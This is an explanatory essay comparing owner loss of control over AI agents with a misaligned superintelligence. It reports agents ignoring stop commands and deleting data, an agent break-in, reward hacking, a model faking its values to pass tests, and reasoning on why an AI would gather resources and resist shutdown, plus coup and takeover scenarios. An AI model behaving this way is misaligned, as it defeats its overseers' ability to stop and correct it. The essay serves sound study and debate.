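# Owners losing control of private AI versus a misaligned superintelligence: two pictures of catastrophe compared

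## What are the two pictures of AI catastrophe?

Some of the ways artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute to a catastrophe require someone who intends harm, such as a terrorist using it to design a pathogen. The two pictures compared here do not. In the superintelligence picture, the usual subject of books and films, an AI far more capable than humanity pursues goals that conflict with human ones, and nobody can stop it. In the less familiar owner-control picture, companies and their customers run AI that is powerful but well short of that level, and the damage comes from their failure to direct it, limit it or switch it off. The two are easy to confuse because both involve an AI doing damage that nobody ordered, and both would probably begin on a private company's computers, since private companies build most of the leading systems.

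Neither picture is a consensus forecast. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review guided by more than 100 experts, found opinion divided on whether AI could escape human control with disastrous results. Some researchers think human extinction is plausible. Others expect that AI will never gain the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time.

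A model is the trained program at the core of an AI product, and a frontier model is one of the most capable of its day. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses "frontier AI" more broadly, to include the agents and robots that people build on such models. An agent is an AI system that takes many steps on its own to complete a task, using tools such as a browser or a command line. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agents as working "with little to no human oversight". An agent may also hand parts of the job to other agents. The owner of an AI system is the company or person that builds or runs it and is responsible for what it does. Often a developer, which trains the model, shares that role with an operator, which puts it to work in, for example, a bank. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models inside the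 company, often before any release.

An AI is misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses means, that the people responsible for it did not want, and it need not be very intelligent to do so. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an early chatbot that told a user "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking, and nobody has built it. Misalignment can occur in both pictures but superintelligence in only one, and a fair amount of confusion comes from treating the two as the same thing.

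### The pictures side by side

In the superintelligence picture, a developer trains a system much more capable than any person, and the training leaves it with goals somewhat different from the intended ones. Developers can test how a model behaves, but they cannot reliably determine its goals. Whatever those goals are, money, computing power and freedom from interference would help the system achieve them. It therefore has a reason to acquire these things, and to hide that it is doing so until nobody can take them back. When it stops cooperating, people cannot outthink it, and they die or lose any say over the future, mostly because they are in the way. Nate Soares, who heads an AI-risk nonprofit, and Eliezer Yudkowsky called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As the word "anyone" implies, a conscientious owner would do little better than a careless one on this view.

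The owner-control picture does not require a superintelligence. Developers and operators give large numbers of capable agents access to networks and accounts, along with permission to act, because agents without these are not much use and competitors are doing the same. Then someone supervises the agents badly. For example, a test environment has a security hole and nobody reads the alerts, or the agents can't be switched off without shutting down the business. The agents might be misaligned, or they might be doing exactly what a sloppy instruction asked for. Harm spreads through a power grid or a payment system before anyone halts it, and in the worst version people cannot halt it because too much depends on the AI. People who hold the full version of this picture also claim that this catastrophe is the more likely of the two, since it can happen without superintelligence.

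The same small event can fit both pictures. *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026) describes an AI safety director at Meta whose own agent deleted her emails in bulk while ignoring her repeated commands to stop. On the owner-control picture, this is a small case of the danger itself, because an operator could not halt a system she was running. David Krueger, founder of the organisation Evitable, saw it as a warning of something much bigger. His commentary, published in Fortune in March 2026, ends by calling on people to prevent "superintelligent rogue AI", if necessary by eliminating the advanced chips that AI development depends on.

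| | Owner-control picture | Superintelligence picture |
|---|---|---|
| What fails | The owner's supervision of its AI, and the barriers around it | The attempt to give the AI the intended goals |
| How capable the AI must be | Able to do serious damage with the access it has, but below superintelligence | Far beyond the best humans at nearly everything |
| How many systems | Usually many, often with different owners | Usually one, or copies that act as one |
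| How fast it happens | Anywhere from minutes to years | Perhaps a long quiet period, then too fast to answer |
| Would a more careful owner have prevented it? | Often | Only by not building it, or by first finding a reliable way to give it the right goals |
| How it might end | Great damage, usually repairable; at worst, a dependence on harmful AI that people cannot undo | Extinction, or the permanent loss of human power |

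The two pictures overlap more than a table suggests. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for an AI to escape human control in a way that is impossible or extremely costly to reverse. The AI must have the capability, a propensity to use it harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity, which depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. People who worry about superintelligence concentrate on capability and propensity because they assume a clever enough system would obtain whatever access it lacked. People who worry about owners concentrate on the environment because owners set it. The two groups differ partly in emphasis, but they also disagree about whether an owner who restricts an AI's access can count on the restriction holding.

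### Where the distinction comes from

The superintelligence picture is much older. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, a taxonomy of society-wide risks from AI, trace it from Samuel Butler's 1863 fiction to the computing pioneers of the mid-twentieth century. Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that it would be hard to make sure the purpose put into a machine was the one people really wanted. I. J. Good added in 1966 that a machine might repeatedly improve itself, fast enough for people to lose control of it. Critch and Russell observed that in 2023 most research papers on the largest risks still dealt with a single misaligned system. Russell had earlier framed the problem in a similar way, treating humanity as one person and its machines as one machine, but he and Critch now called that framing insufficient.

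They instead sorted risks by who is accountable, asking whose actions led to the harm, whether those actors were unified, and whether they acted deliberately. This gives six types. In one, nobody in particular is responsible. In three others, somebody built the technology, and either its effects were bigger than expected, they were worse than expected, or the builder did not care about them. The other two involve deliberate weaponisation.

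Their story about the uncaring builder is close to a pure case of the owner-control picture, and nothing in it has to be smarter than a person. A company called X-corp lets an automated system try out changes to its product. The system learns that X-corp gains users when users cause problems for one another that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain, but it never seems a convenient time to change a profitable strategy. An outside audit finds no fault because nobody can understand the system, and X-corp goes on growing.

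Another of their stories, the "production web", is harder to assign to either picture. Competing firms adopt software that automates management and, within a few years, almost every other job. Firms that insist on human workers cannot match their automated competitors' prices. Automated companies in materials, construction and freight trade more and more with one another, until together they need nothing from anyone else, and their boards cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the facilities are too secure and too necessary to shut down. By then farmland and drinking water are also running out, and in the worst case humanity goes extinct.

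No single superintelligence does this, and one careful owner could not have prevented it, because a company that slowed down would have lost its place to one that did not. Critch and Russell cite the 2010 "flash crash" as a mild precedent. Share-trading algorithms belonging to many firms interacted and knocked more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, though people were able to step in and reverse the damage. The owner-control picture is clearest when there is an identifiable owner to hold responsible, and less clear when the harm comes from many owners' systems at once.

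*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) makes almost the same distinction as these two pictures. It lists malicious use, competitive races, organisational risks and rogue AIs as separate sources of catastrophe. By organisational risks it means accidents, and most of its precedents come from other industries, including the Challenger space shuttle disaster, Chernobyl, and a 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet military laboratory that killed at least 66 people. Its AI example is from OpenAI, where researchers tidying up code accidentally flipped the sign of the reward they were using to train a model to give uplifting answers. Overnight, the model began producing hate-filled and sexually explicit text. It was learning what the training rewarded, not pursuing a hidden purpose.

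Rogue AIs they treated as a different sort of problem, and a more technical one. An oil spill does not resist the people cleaning it up, whereas an AI with goals of its own might make backup copies in case somebody deactivated it. The stories that Hendrycks and colleagues wrote for the two categories bring out the difference. In "Weak Safety Culture", executives talk a chief risk officer out of delaying a new model, and terrorists later use the company's most capable system to steal nuclear and biological secrets. In "Treacherous Turn", the company does much of what a careful company would do: it runs a large battery of tests and keeps retraining the system until it passes them. What the system has learned is to pass tests. More diligence would very likely have changed the first outcome, but more diligence of that kind would not have changed the second. (Human villains finish off "Weak Safety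 Culture", so organisational risk in this sense is wider than the owner-control picture. An owner's lapse can let a thief in as well as let an agent out.)

Care may not prevent all the accidents, either. Hendrycks and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that accidents are a normal result of complex systems, because nobody can foresee how all the parts will interact. At Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that partly melted down in 1979, a maintenance tag covered the lights that would have shown operators that a valve was closed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies Perrow's argument to AI agents. If the argument holds for them, a diligent owner will have fewer accidents but still some, which is why the table has "often" rather than "yes". Perrow concluded that society might redesign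 or abandon some technologies.

### A picture without a founding text

The owner-control picture has no founding statement. Readers have to piece it together from several writers, some of whom accept only part of it and would probably reject the rest.

One starting point is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They described AI as a tool that people can and should remain in control of, and objected to treating it like a separate species. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argued in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that known methods of control would have prevented the break-in and that companies should be liable for what their agents do. They also admitted they had been too confident that companies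 would take basic precautions. They share the owner-control diagnosis, but they deny that rogue agents are inherently catastrophic and would rather identify specific dangers, such as cyberattacks, and build defences against each.

In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the law professor Kate Klonick (2026) puts the blame in the same place: "They escaped because someone left the door open." She adds that most existing and proposed AI rules do not cover internal deployment at all. Her concern is with ordinary firms that cut corners and harm third parties, and she does not argue that this leads to catastrophe. *AI Isn't That Dangerous*, a newsletter essay by Gyges (2026), argues more bluntly that the companies are dangerous but people can simply unplug the AI. This view keeps the owner-control picture's claim that companies are dangerous but leaves out the claim that makes it frightening, that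 owners could lose control of their AI.

Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, attack the rival picture instead. They see a contradiction in the idea of an all-powerful general intelligence that carries out a command to ruinous lengths without noticing that the command has become absurd, since a truly general intelligence would question its instructions. This argument has some force against the old image of a machine that takes its orders too literally, but much less against a machine that understands perfectly well and has other goals. Hendrycks and colleagues had already made this point by comparison with sociopaths, who have moral awareness but do not always act on it.

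Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, judged the data losses from OpenAI's hacks "fairly benign" but thought worse outcomes were easy to imagine. *Ultrahazardous* is a legal term for activities, such as blasting, whose operators must pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) goes further and describes how internal deployment could lead to catastrophic harm. Developers are delegating a growing share of their AI research to agents. If one of those agents is misaligned and has an employee's access, it could slow down safety research or poison the data that trains its successor, which might then be misaligned as well. That sequence starts with an owner handing over work it could not adequately supervise. Whether it still fits the owner-control picture later depends on how capable the successors become.

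## What does it mean for an owner to lose control of an AI?

"Loss of control" can mean anything from an agent ignoring an instruction to the end of humanity, and people who disagree about whether it has already happened often just mean different things by the phrase. An invented case helps to tell the meanings apart. A wholesaler rents a frontier model from its developer and builds an agent on it to tidy up the wholesaler's orders in a supplier's computer system, with instructions to touch nothing else. At two in the morning, while trying to clear error messages, the agent deletes the supplier's stock and customer records. An employee notices at eight and cuts off the agent's access, which stops it. The supplier restores most of the data from a backup. The damage comes to about $200,000, and nobody is hurt.

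It seems natural to say that the wholesaler lost control of its agent for six hours. Only some official definitions of loss of control cover this case, partly because they differ on whose control counts.

### Whose control?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the phrase "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The definition therefore does not apply if the wholesaler can't stop its agent but the supplier, the developer or the company that rents out the servers can. The invented case falls far short of the definition, because an employee regained control as soon as she tried. The report covers failures of that kind under a different heading, reliability.

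The 2025 edition of their report required "no clear path to regaining control", which left it unclear whether an extremely costly path counted. Under the 2026 wording, control is also lost if regaining it would be extremely costly. This matters for the owner-control picture because, in its worst version, people could switch off the AI only by shutting down something they cannot do without. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) keeps the older phrase, and it too refers to humanity's control rather than any particular owner's.

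The European Union's definition is vaguer. It comes from the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice that developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can follow to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The chapter defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It doesn't specify which humans, so they could be the developer's engineers, a customer's staff or all of humanity, and it sets no minimum for damage or duration.

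Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, applied the definitions in the Code and the 2025 Safety Report to a real event much like the invented one. A coding agent had wiped an entire production database, the live data a business runs on, despite explicit instructions to change nothing. They concluded that the event met the Code's definition, because the user could not reliably direct the agent, but not the Safety Report's, because regaining control was simple. The same conclusions would presumably apply to the wholesaler's night.

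The Code may not cover this case, though. It is about "systemic" risks, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale, and its signatories agree to read doubtful cases in that light. One supplier's missing records would hardly qualify. The definition is also about models, whereas the wholesaler stopped only its own agent, and the underlying model kept working for every other customer.

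California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, does name the owner. Under the statute, reproduced in an online archive of AI laws as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), one kind of "catastrophic risk" involves a frontier model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The risk counts only if a single incident could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The wholesaler's agent caused one five-thousandth of the $1 billion threshold in damage. Developers must also report any "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", even if only one person is injured, but the statute does not define "loss of control".

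"Evading" suggests an AI slipping past an owner who was trying to control it. In the owner-control picture, the owner more typically wasn't watching, and a neighbouring clause fits that case better. It covers cyberattacks, and acts that would be crimes such as theft or extortion if a human did them, when a model commits them "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The same 50-person or $1 billion threshold applies.

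At the other extreme, a bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 defines loss of control very broadly. Its definition, as quoted by Stix and colleagues, covers any AI system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming by human designers or operators". Read literally, that includes the wholesaler's case, and also any chatbot that ignores a request for a shorter answer.

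### Control as getting what you set out to get

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that even people who write about losing control at length rarely explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This excludes outcomes that would happen anyway, such as the sunrise, and outcomes that come from luck, such as winning the lottery. A person, a company or a country can set the goals, and pursues them through what they call a system, which can include staff and other firms as well as machines.

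On this account, being in control has four requirements, and the wholesaler had some trouble with all of them. The first is being able to set goals and reset them as circumstances change. The wholesaler had set a goal, but nobody was awake between two and eight to change it. The second is a working control loop, a continual cycle of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. The sensing failed because no alert reached anyone, but the deciding and intervening worked once the employee knew. The third is what the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby called "requisite variety", which means enough capacity to counter whatever disturbances arise. One employee with the power to revoke access could handle one agent, but probably not a thousand at once. The fourth is that the goals of the parts have to serve the goals of the whole. The agent was trying to clear error messages, and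 this no longer served a company that wanted to keep its supplier.

These conditions can fail without any obvious incident. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 14 specialists in fields such as AI security and intelligence gathering. It found that as agents prove useful, people review the results less critically, lose track of what the agents have done and gradually hand over authority they never meant to give. Two studies that Bengio and colleagues describe make this plausible. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. In a clinical study, doctors who had used AI assistance for several months became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. Both studies looked at individuals, so they are only suggestive evidence about companies.

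Whether control has been lost depends on whose control is meant and on the level of goal. The wholesaler lost control of an overnight chore but not of its business. The supplier lost control of its own records, despite never having owned an AI, and the wider public lost no control. People can also lose control without an AI gaining it. One example from Chin and colleagues is a court system swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. They conclude that AI far below superintelligence can cause people to lose control, and that this has long been possible.

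That conclusion supports the owner-control picture less than it might seem to, because the definition is so broad that a shipping company loses some control whenever a storm delays its fleet. Chin and colleagues also let whoever sets a goal decide what counts as achieving it reliably, so a company satisfied with an agent that obeys nine nights in ten could consider itself in control. Their framework is useful for finding out what went wrong on a particular night, but it isn't meant to compare the severity of that failure with the end of the world.

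### How bad, and for how long?

Stix and colleagues tried to provide such a ranking. Their grades are useful because an event can count as a failure without being a catastrophe. A *deviation* does some harm but is relatively easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain, though containment is still possible and may require great sacrifices. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, and their main example is human extinction.

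They arrived at these grades by reviewing 130 works, which contained 40 scenarios of loss of control. They wanted to classify each scenario by its severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and its persistence (how difficult it is to interrupt the harm), and used economic damage as a stand-in for both, though they could estimate it for only 12 of the scenarios. The border between deviation and bounded loss of control comes from the US Department of Homeland Security, which in 2011 treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion or more, or about $1.4 billion after adjusting for inflation.

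The wholesaler's night is therefore a deviation, with about one seven-thousandth of the damage needed for the next grade. (The gap looks smaller on their chart, whose scale is logarithmic and runs from 0 at $1 to 100 at $550 trillion. By their formula the night scores about 36, and the border is at 62.)

Because the chart uses one dollar figure for both severity and persistence, an AI that did little damage but that nobody could ever get rid of would look the same as a small accident that ended in minutes. The chart is also a poor guide to how common each grade is. The 12 scenarios range from $30 billion to $550 trillion, so none is in the deviation grade, and four end in extinction, partly because extinction is one of the easier outcomes to put a price on.

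*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control without considering severity. The definition had to work as a test that a program could apply automatically to AI agents in a simulation, so it depends on what an agent does, regardless of what it seems to intend. Loss of control occurs when an agent takes an action its operator has not authorised in that situation, the action changes something observable outside the agent, and no safeguard interrupts the change. Considering an unauthorised action does not count, and neither does attempting one that the system blocks.

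By this test, the wholesaler lost control with the first deletion, at about two in the morning, and stopping the agent at eight doesn't change that. If the supplier's system had refused the deletion, the wholesaler would not have lost control, even if the agent had made the same attempt. An investigator can apply the test from logs without any theory of what the agent wanted, which is a big practical advantage. But the test treats deleting one record the same as deleting a million, and it depends entirely on what the operator authorised. If the wholesaler had ordered its agent to wreck the supplier's records, nobody would have lost control by Ying and colleagues' test, even though the supplier would have been harmed.

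### When the owner is in control and society is not

There are four possible cases, since the owner, society, both or neither may be in control. "Society" here means people in general, acting through institutions such as governments, courts and markets.

| | Society can still correct what happens | Society cannot |
|---|---|---|
| The owner can direct and stop its AI | Ordinary use, including harmful orders that courts and police can deal with | An owner seizes power with obedient AI; or gradual disempowerment |
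| The owner cannot | An owner's failure, such as the wholesaler's night | The superintelligence picture, and the worst version of the owner-control picture |

The owner-control picture starts with cases in which an owner loses control of an AI but society does not. Bollinger and colleagues distinguish an agent that escapes and gathers resources for itself from one that an institution deploys legitimately and that then exceeds its intended limits. The first requires abilities that they thought current systems had not fully demonstrated, while the second requires no new ones. Their example of the second is from December 2025, when a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, was given a routine bug to fix. It decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the whole production environment, which put a service out of action for 13 hours. The owner briefly lost control of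 the agent, but society was never in danger of losing anything. Elsewhere in the paper, Bollinger and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed a real incident of loss of control, so they apparently meant something stronger by the term.

At the top right, the AI does exactly what its owner wants. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a company executive who, with a few trusted researchers, has unrestricted access to the company's next AI system and begins using it to consolidate power. Unlike a traditional coup, this would need the cooperation of very few people. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises work on such coups by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who suggested that a developer could build AI that appeared to serve the law but was secretly loyal to one person. They thought leaders of AI projects were the most likely culprits, especially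 once AI had replaced the employees who might have objected. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds the danger that someone could take over an automated army through a hidden backdoor or instructions planted by an insider.

A company might even overpower a state. Ajeya Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence in 2026 that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, much as the police need cars to catch criminals in cars. The leading companies are within a few months of one another, so for now nobody has to depend on just one of them. But if AI greatly accelerated AI research, a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in capability, and people would have to rely on the leader's AI to defend themselves against it. If the military and the police ran on a system that was secretly loyal to the company's chief executive, the chief executive would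 in effect control the government. Or the company could keep its best system to itself and use it to develop weapons. This scenario requires AI well beyond human ability, as the superintelligence picture does, but the AI need not have goals of its own.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) fairly points out that concentrated power is not yet a catastrophe, and that an argument for catastrophe must also explain how the power becomes harmful and why nothing corrects it. Cotra gives a decent explanation of why nothing would correct it, which is that the institutions that ought to restrain the company would depend on it. She says less about why the company would abuse its position, and mostly argues that no private company should hold such a position.

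None of this is loss of control as the Safety Report, the EU Code or the California statute defines it, because somebody has control throughout. (The Code lists concentration of power separately, among risks to consider.) It also falls outside the owner-control picture, in which the owner loses control. The distinction matters in practice because an AI that followed its owner's instructions perfectly would have left the supplier's records alone, but would also be just what an executive planning a coup needed. Cotra instead suggests limiting the owner, by requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company.

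Gradual disempowerment belongs in the same part of the table, and it can happen without anyone intending harm. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but mostly because these systems have always needed people to function. Pay for labour accounts for about 60% of US economic output, and consumer spending, which depends heavily on that pay, accounts for about 70%. An economy that neglected people would soon run short of workers and customers.

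Suppose that AI can do most jobs better and more cheaply. Each company that replaces its staff is making a sensible decision, and its AI agents do what it asks. But wages fall, people can buy less, and strikes have less force. A state that taxes AI profits instead of citizens' work has less reason to listen to citizens. Companies spend some of their new wealth on persuading politicians and the public to accept more automation, which makes it harder to correct these economic changes through politics.

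In the milder outcome, relative disempowerment, people may be comfortable and even richer than before, but almost all economic activity serves purposes that have nothing to do with them. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs. This could happen without AI systems seeking power in a coordinated way, and even if each system were aligned with its designers' intentions.

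The owners here can direct and stop their AI, but competition leaves them little freedom over whether to use it. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to eventually work at a scale, speed and complexity that people cannot oversee closely. So "the owner is in control" probably describes the early stages better than the late ones. The late stages look more like Critch and Russell's production web, where company boards can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people.

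In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Jedlička objects that societies would resist a slide into catastrophe. He notes that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes things worse, not feedback that slows the decline, and that they almost entirely leave out organised opposition. People act on what they expect, as in a bank run, so the prospect of losing their place to AI could set off major conflict long before they lost it. This is a serious gap in the account, but including resistance would not necessarily imply a safer future. Jedlička himself expects sudden shifts and reversals.

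Kulveit and colleagues asked whether people would notice and organise. Their reply, that economic pressure would spill over into politics and culture, explains why resistance would be difficult but not why there would be so little of it. A better reply available to them is that even the most oppressive regimes of the past relied on human labour, which gave people some power over them. AI that replaced the labour would remove that power, so resistance would have to come early, while employers and governments still needed the people who were resisting.

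## How would a misaligned superintelligence cause a catastrophe?

Gradual disempowerment would at least leave people time to organise against it. In the superintelligence picture they would probably get no such chance, because the AI would have every reason to seem harmless until resistance was useless. The argument for expecting this has five premises:

1. AI will come to far exceed human ability.
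2. Such an AI will pursue goals.
3. Present training methods do not reliably give an AI the goals its developers want.
4. Most goals give an AI reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown.
5. Such an AI could prevail over human resistance.

If all five are true, a developer that builds a superintelligence with current methods should expect disaster. The argument doesn't require the AI to be conscious or to hate anyone.

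*The Problem*, a 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit Soares heads, presents a strong version of the argument. It treats each step as very likely and extinction as the default outcome. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review for philosophers, go through much the same reasoning but advise readers to treat it as aiming at plausibility, not proof. The difference matters because five plausible premises are a reason to worry, but near-certainty about the conclusion requires near-certainty about each premise. Some reviewers thought Yudkowsky and Soares's book did not justify that much confidence. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complained of premises that the book never fully explains, and Kraus titled a 2025 review *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

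### Far beyond human ability

MIRI sees no reason for AI progress to stop at the level of a clever person. A transistor can switch at least ten million times faster than a neuron can fire. The birth canal limited the size of human brains, but a developer can sometimes get ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. In several fields, AI has spent little or no time at the level of the best humans before surpassing them. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, took three days to go from knowing nothing to playing far better than any person, without studying any human games.

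The philosopher David Chalmers set out a more general argument in 2010. An AI as capable as people could help build one more capable than most people, which could help build a better one still, and so on. Chalmers relied on a "proportionality thesis", which says that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

Bales and colleagues question whether the equation makes sense. Multiplication works for quantities such as length, where one thing can be twice another. If levels of intelligence can only be ranked, like finishing places in an untimed race, then "10% more intelligent" means nothing. Even if it does mean something, each improvement might bring a smaller gain than the last. Diminishing returns would not necessarily defeat the argument, because proportionality only has to hold until intelligence reaches a very high level. Bales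 and colleagues find neither side fully convincing.

The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks superintelligence is a fantasy. In September 2026, several Anthropic employees said publicly that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. Newport replied in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence or whether one is possible. He added that making language models larger would not be nearly enough to produce one, and that self-improving AI was a trope from the 1960s.

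Newport is right that nobody has published a recipe for superintelligence, but his claim that "many, many" key innovations are still missing is hard to reconcile with the pace of progress in 2026. One reader of the essay pointed out that the best models scored no more than 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a difficult test of non-verbal reasoning, early in the year and had solved it by September. Another reader objected that benchmarks are self-contained checks of knowledge and a poor measure of raw intelligence. That objection has some merit, since a model can excel at problems with checkable answers and still be poor at running a laboratory or winning a conflict. In any case, the premise does not depend on language models or on a date. If superintelligence needs a different method and another thirty years, Newport has shown only that the danger is further away.

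### Goals without desires

Many people's first objection is that machines don't want anything. The mathematician Timothy Gowers raised it with Yudkowsky in a recorded conversation in January 2025, saying that an AI that wanted to kill us would need to have wants. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), Gowers classes his arguments from that time as "layer-1", meaning that they come to mind first and already have well-known replies, though he remains very uncertain about the conclusion. Others still make this objection. Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025) questions whether people should reason about AI as though it had preferences, and Boudry's answer in *What Does AI Want?* is "nothing much".

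MIRI replies that the argument depends only on how the AI behaves. The chess program Stockfish has no feelings about winning, but it keeps playing towards a win, and when its opponent blocks one plan it finds another. An AI that can finish a long, complicated project despite unexpected problems has to do something similar. On this view, persistence is a large part of the ability to finish such projects, so developers can't build an AI that has the ability but lacks the persistence.

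Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, written for the research group AI Impacts, has a better objection. She accepts that useful AI will behave as if it had goals, but questions how strongly it will pursue them. At one extreme, a *utility maximiser* always does whatever best serves a single consistent measure of how good outcomes are, and it would have a use for almost everything in the universe. Perfect maximising takes an impossible amount of computation, so every real system falls short of it. A thermostat pushes a room towards 20 degrees. A cleverer one might also open and close the windows, and a far cleverer one might buy up research firms and build a mining empire to hold that temperature. Grace suspects that customers would want AI that pursues its goals much less strongly than that, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who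 pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. An AI could make Walmart more profitable by "behaving like someone who is trying to make Walmart profitable", without taking every opportunity to do so.

One theoretical reason to expect AI to drift towards being a maximiser is that agents with inconsistent preferences can be exploited. Grace imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. If it starts with a pear, a trader can charge it a little to swap for an orange, exchange the orange for a banana for free, then charge it to swap the banana for an apple and the apple for the original pear. An agent that noticed this would want to fix its preferences. But if it did so by valuing oranges and pears equally, the trader could still take it round the same circle of trades, charging it twice instead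 of three times. Becoming more consistent in one place therefore does not guarantee becoming a maximiser. Bales and colleagues also report that the link between avoiding such exploitation and maximising anything is weaker than its early advocates assumed.

Grace also thought in 2022 that companies might mostly choose AI that does not act on its own. They did not, and by late 2026, according to Newport, millions of software developers were using agents every day. Her other point, that an agent that works persistently on a task for hours would not necessarily seize control of a continent to finish it, has held up better. Nobody has established how much further in that direction the demand for useful agents will push AI.

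### Why training might miss

Developers shape a model's goals through training rather than writing them in line by line. In reinforcement learning, a central training technique, the system is scored on its attempts at a task and adjusted to score better next time. Bales and colleagues describe two ways this can produce unwanted behaviour. In *reward misspecification*, the developers score the wrong thing. One system was supposed to win a boat-racing video game but was scored on points it collected along the way, so it learned to steer in circles collecting points. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the score is right, but the system learns a goal that matches it only in the situations it trained in. Another system learned to collect virtual apples while avoiding monsters, and picked up shields for protection. When researchers moved it somewhere without monsters, it kept spending time on shields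 it no longer needed.

MIRI compares AI training to evolution. Natural selection "trained" people to pass on their genes, but they ended up with a taste for sugar and fat, which served that purpose until junk food was invented. MIRI therefore considers stories about badly worded wishes to a genie too optimistic about present methods. Those stories assume that developers can give a system the goal they specify, but MIRI argues that developers cannot yet do this reliably or check whether it has worked.

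Perhaps an AI's goals don't need to be exactly right. People's values differ, and most people would not call it a catastrophe if somebody else's somewhat different values shaped the future. Grace calls the distance between an AI's values and human ones *d*. She thinks *d* doesn't have to be zero, and she sees reasons to expect it to be small. Yudkowsky had argued that human value is fragile, because if one component such as boredom were left out, the best possible future might be a single pleasant moment on repeat. Grace answers that faces could be called fragile too, since a face without a nose looks terrible, yet AI that has learned from photographs hardly ever leaves out the nose. Forgetting boredom is a mistake typical of a person listing values from memory rather than of a system that has learned from a vast number of examples.

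This is a good reply to the older arguments, but Grace notes an important exception. Training might produce a system that understands its situation and imitates the intended values in order to get released. Its real goals could then differ from the intended ones by any amount. The comparison with faces fails here because an image generator gains nothing by drawing faces correctly only when observed. MIRI makes the same point about testing by comparing it to giving a candidate for high office power in a board game. If the candidate knows you are watching, the game would reveal very little about what they would do in office.

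Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that a generally intelligent system would reflect on its goals and revise them towards something coherent and ethical, which is a more careful version of Archer and Suhendra's complaint. The opposite view, the *orthogonality thesis*, is that almost any goal can go with any level of intelligence. Bales and colleagues mostly side with orthogonality, since many intelligent people in history have threatened huge numbers of others without examining their own goals in this way. But they also criticise both sides for not looking closely enough at which goals AI systems are likely to have. They argue that it matters little which goals are possible in principle, because the systems companies build will have goals that reflect the companies' training data, methods and customers.

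### Why almost any goal would do

Imagine an AI whose only goal is to prove theorems. Money would help it, because it could hire research assistants or pay for more computing power. If somebody switched it off, it would prove nothing more, and if somebody gave it a different goal, it would stop trying. It therefore has a reason to acquire money and to prevent both kinds of interference, even though theorems have nothing to do with either. Philosophers call this *instrumental convergence*: a few subgoals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, are useful for a wide variety of final goals. (Not for all of them. An AI whose goal was to do nothing would have little use for money.)

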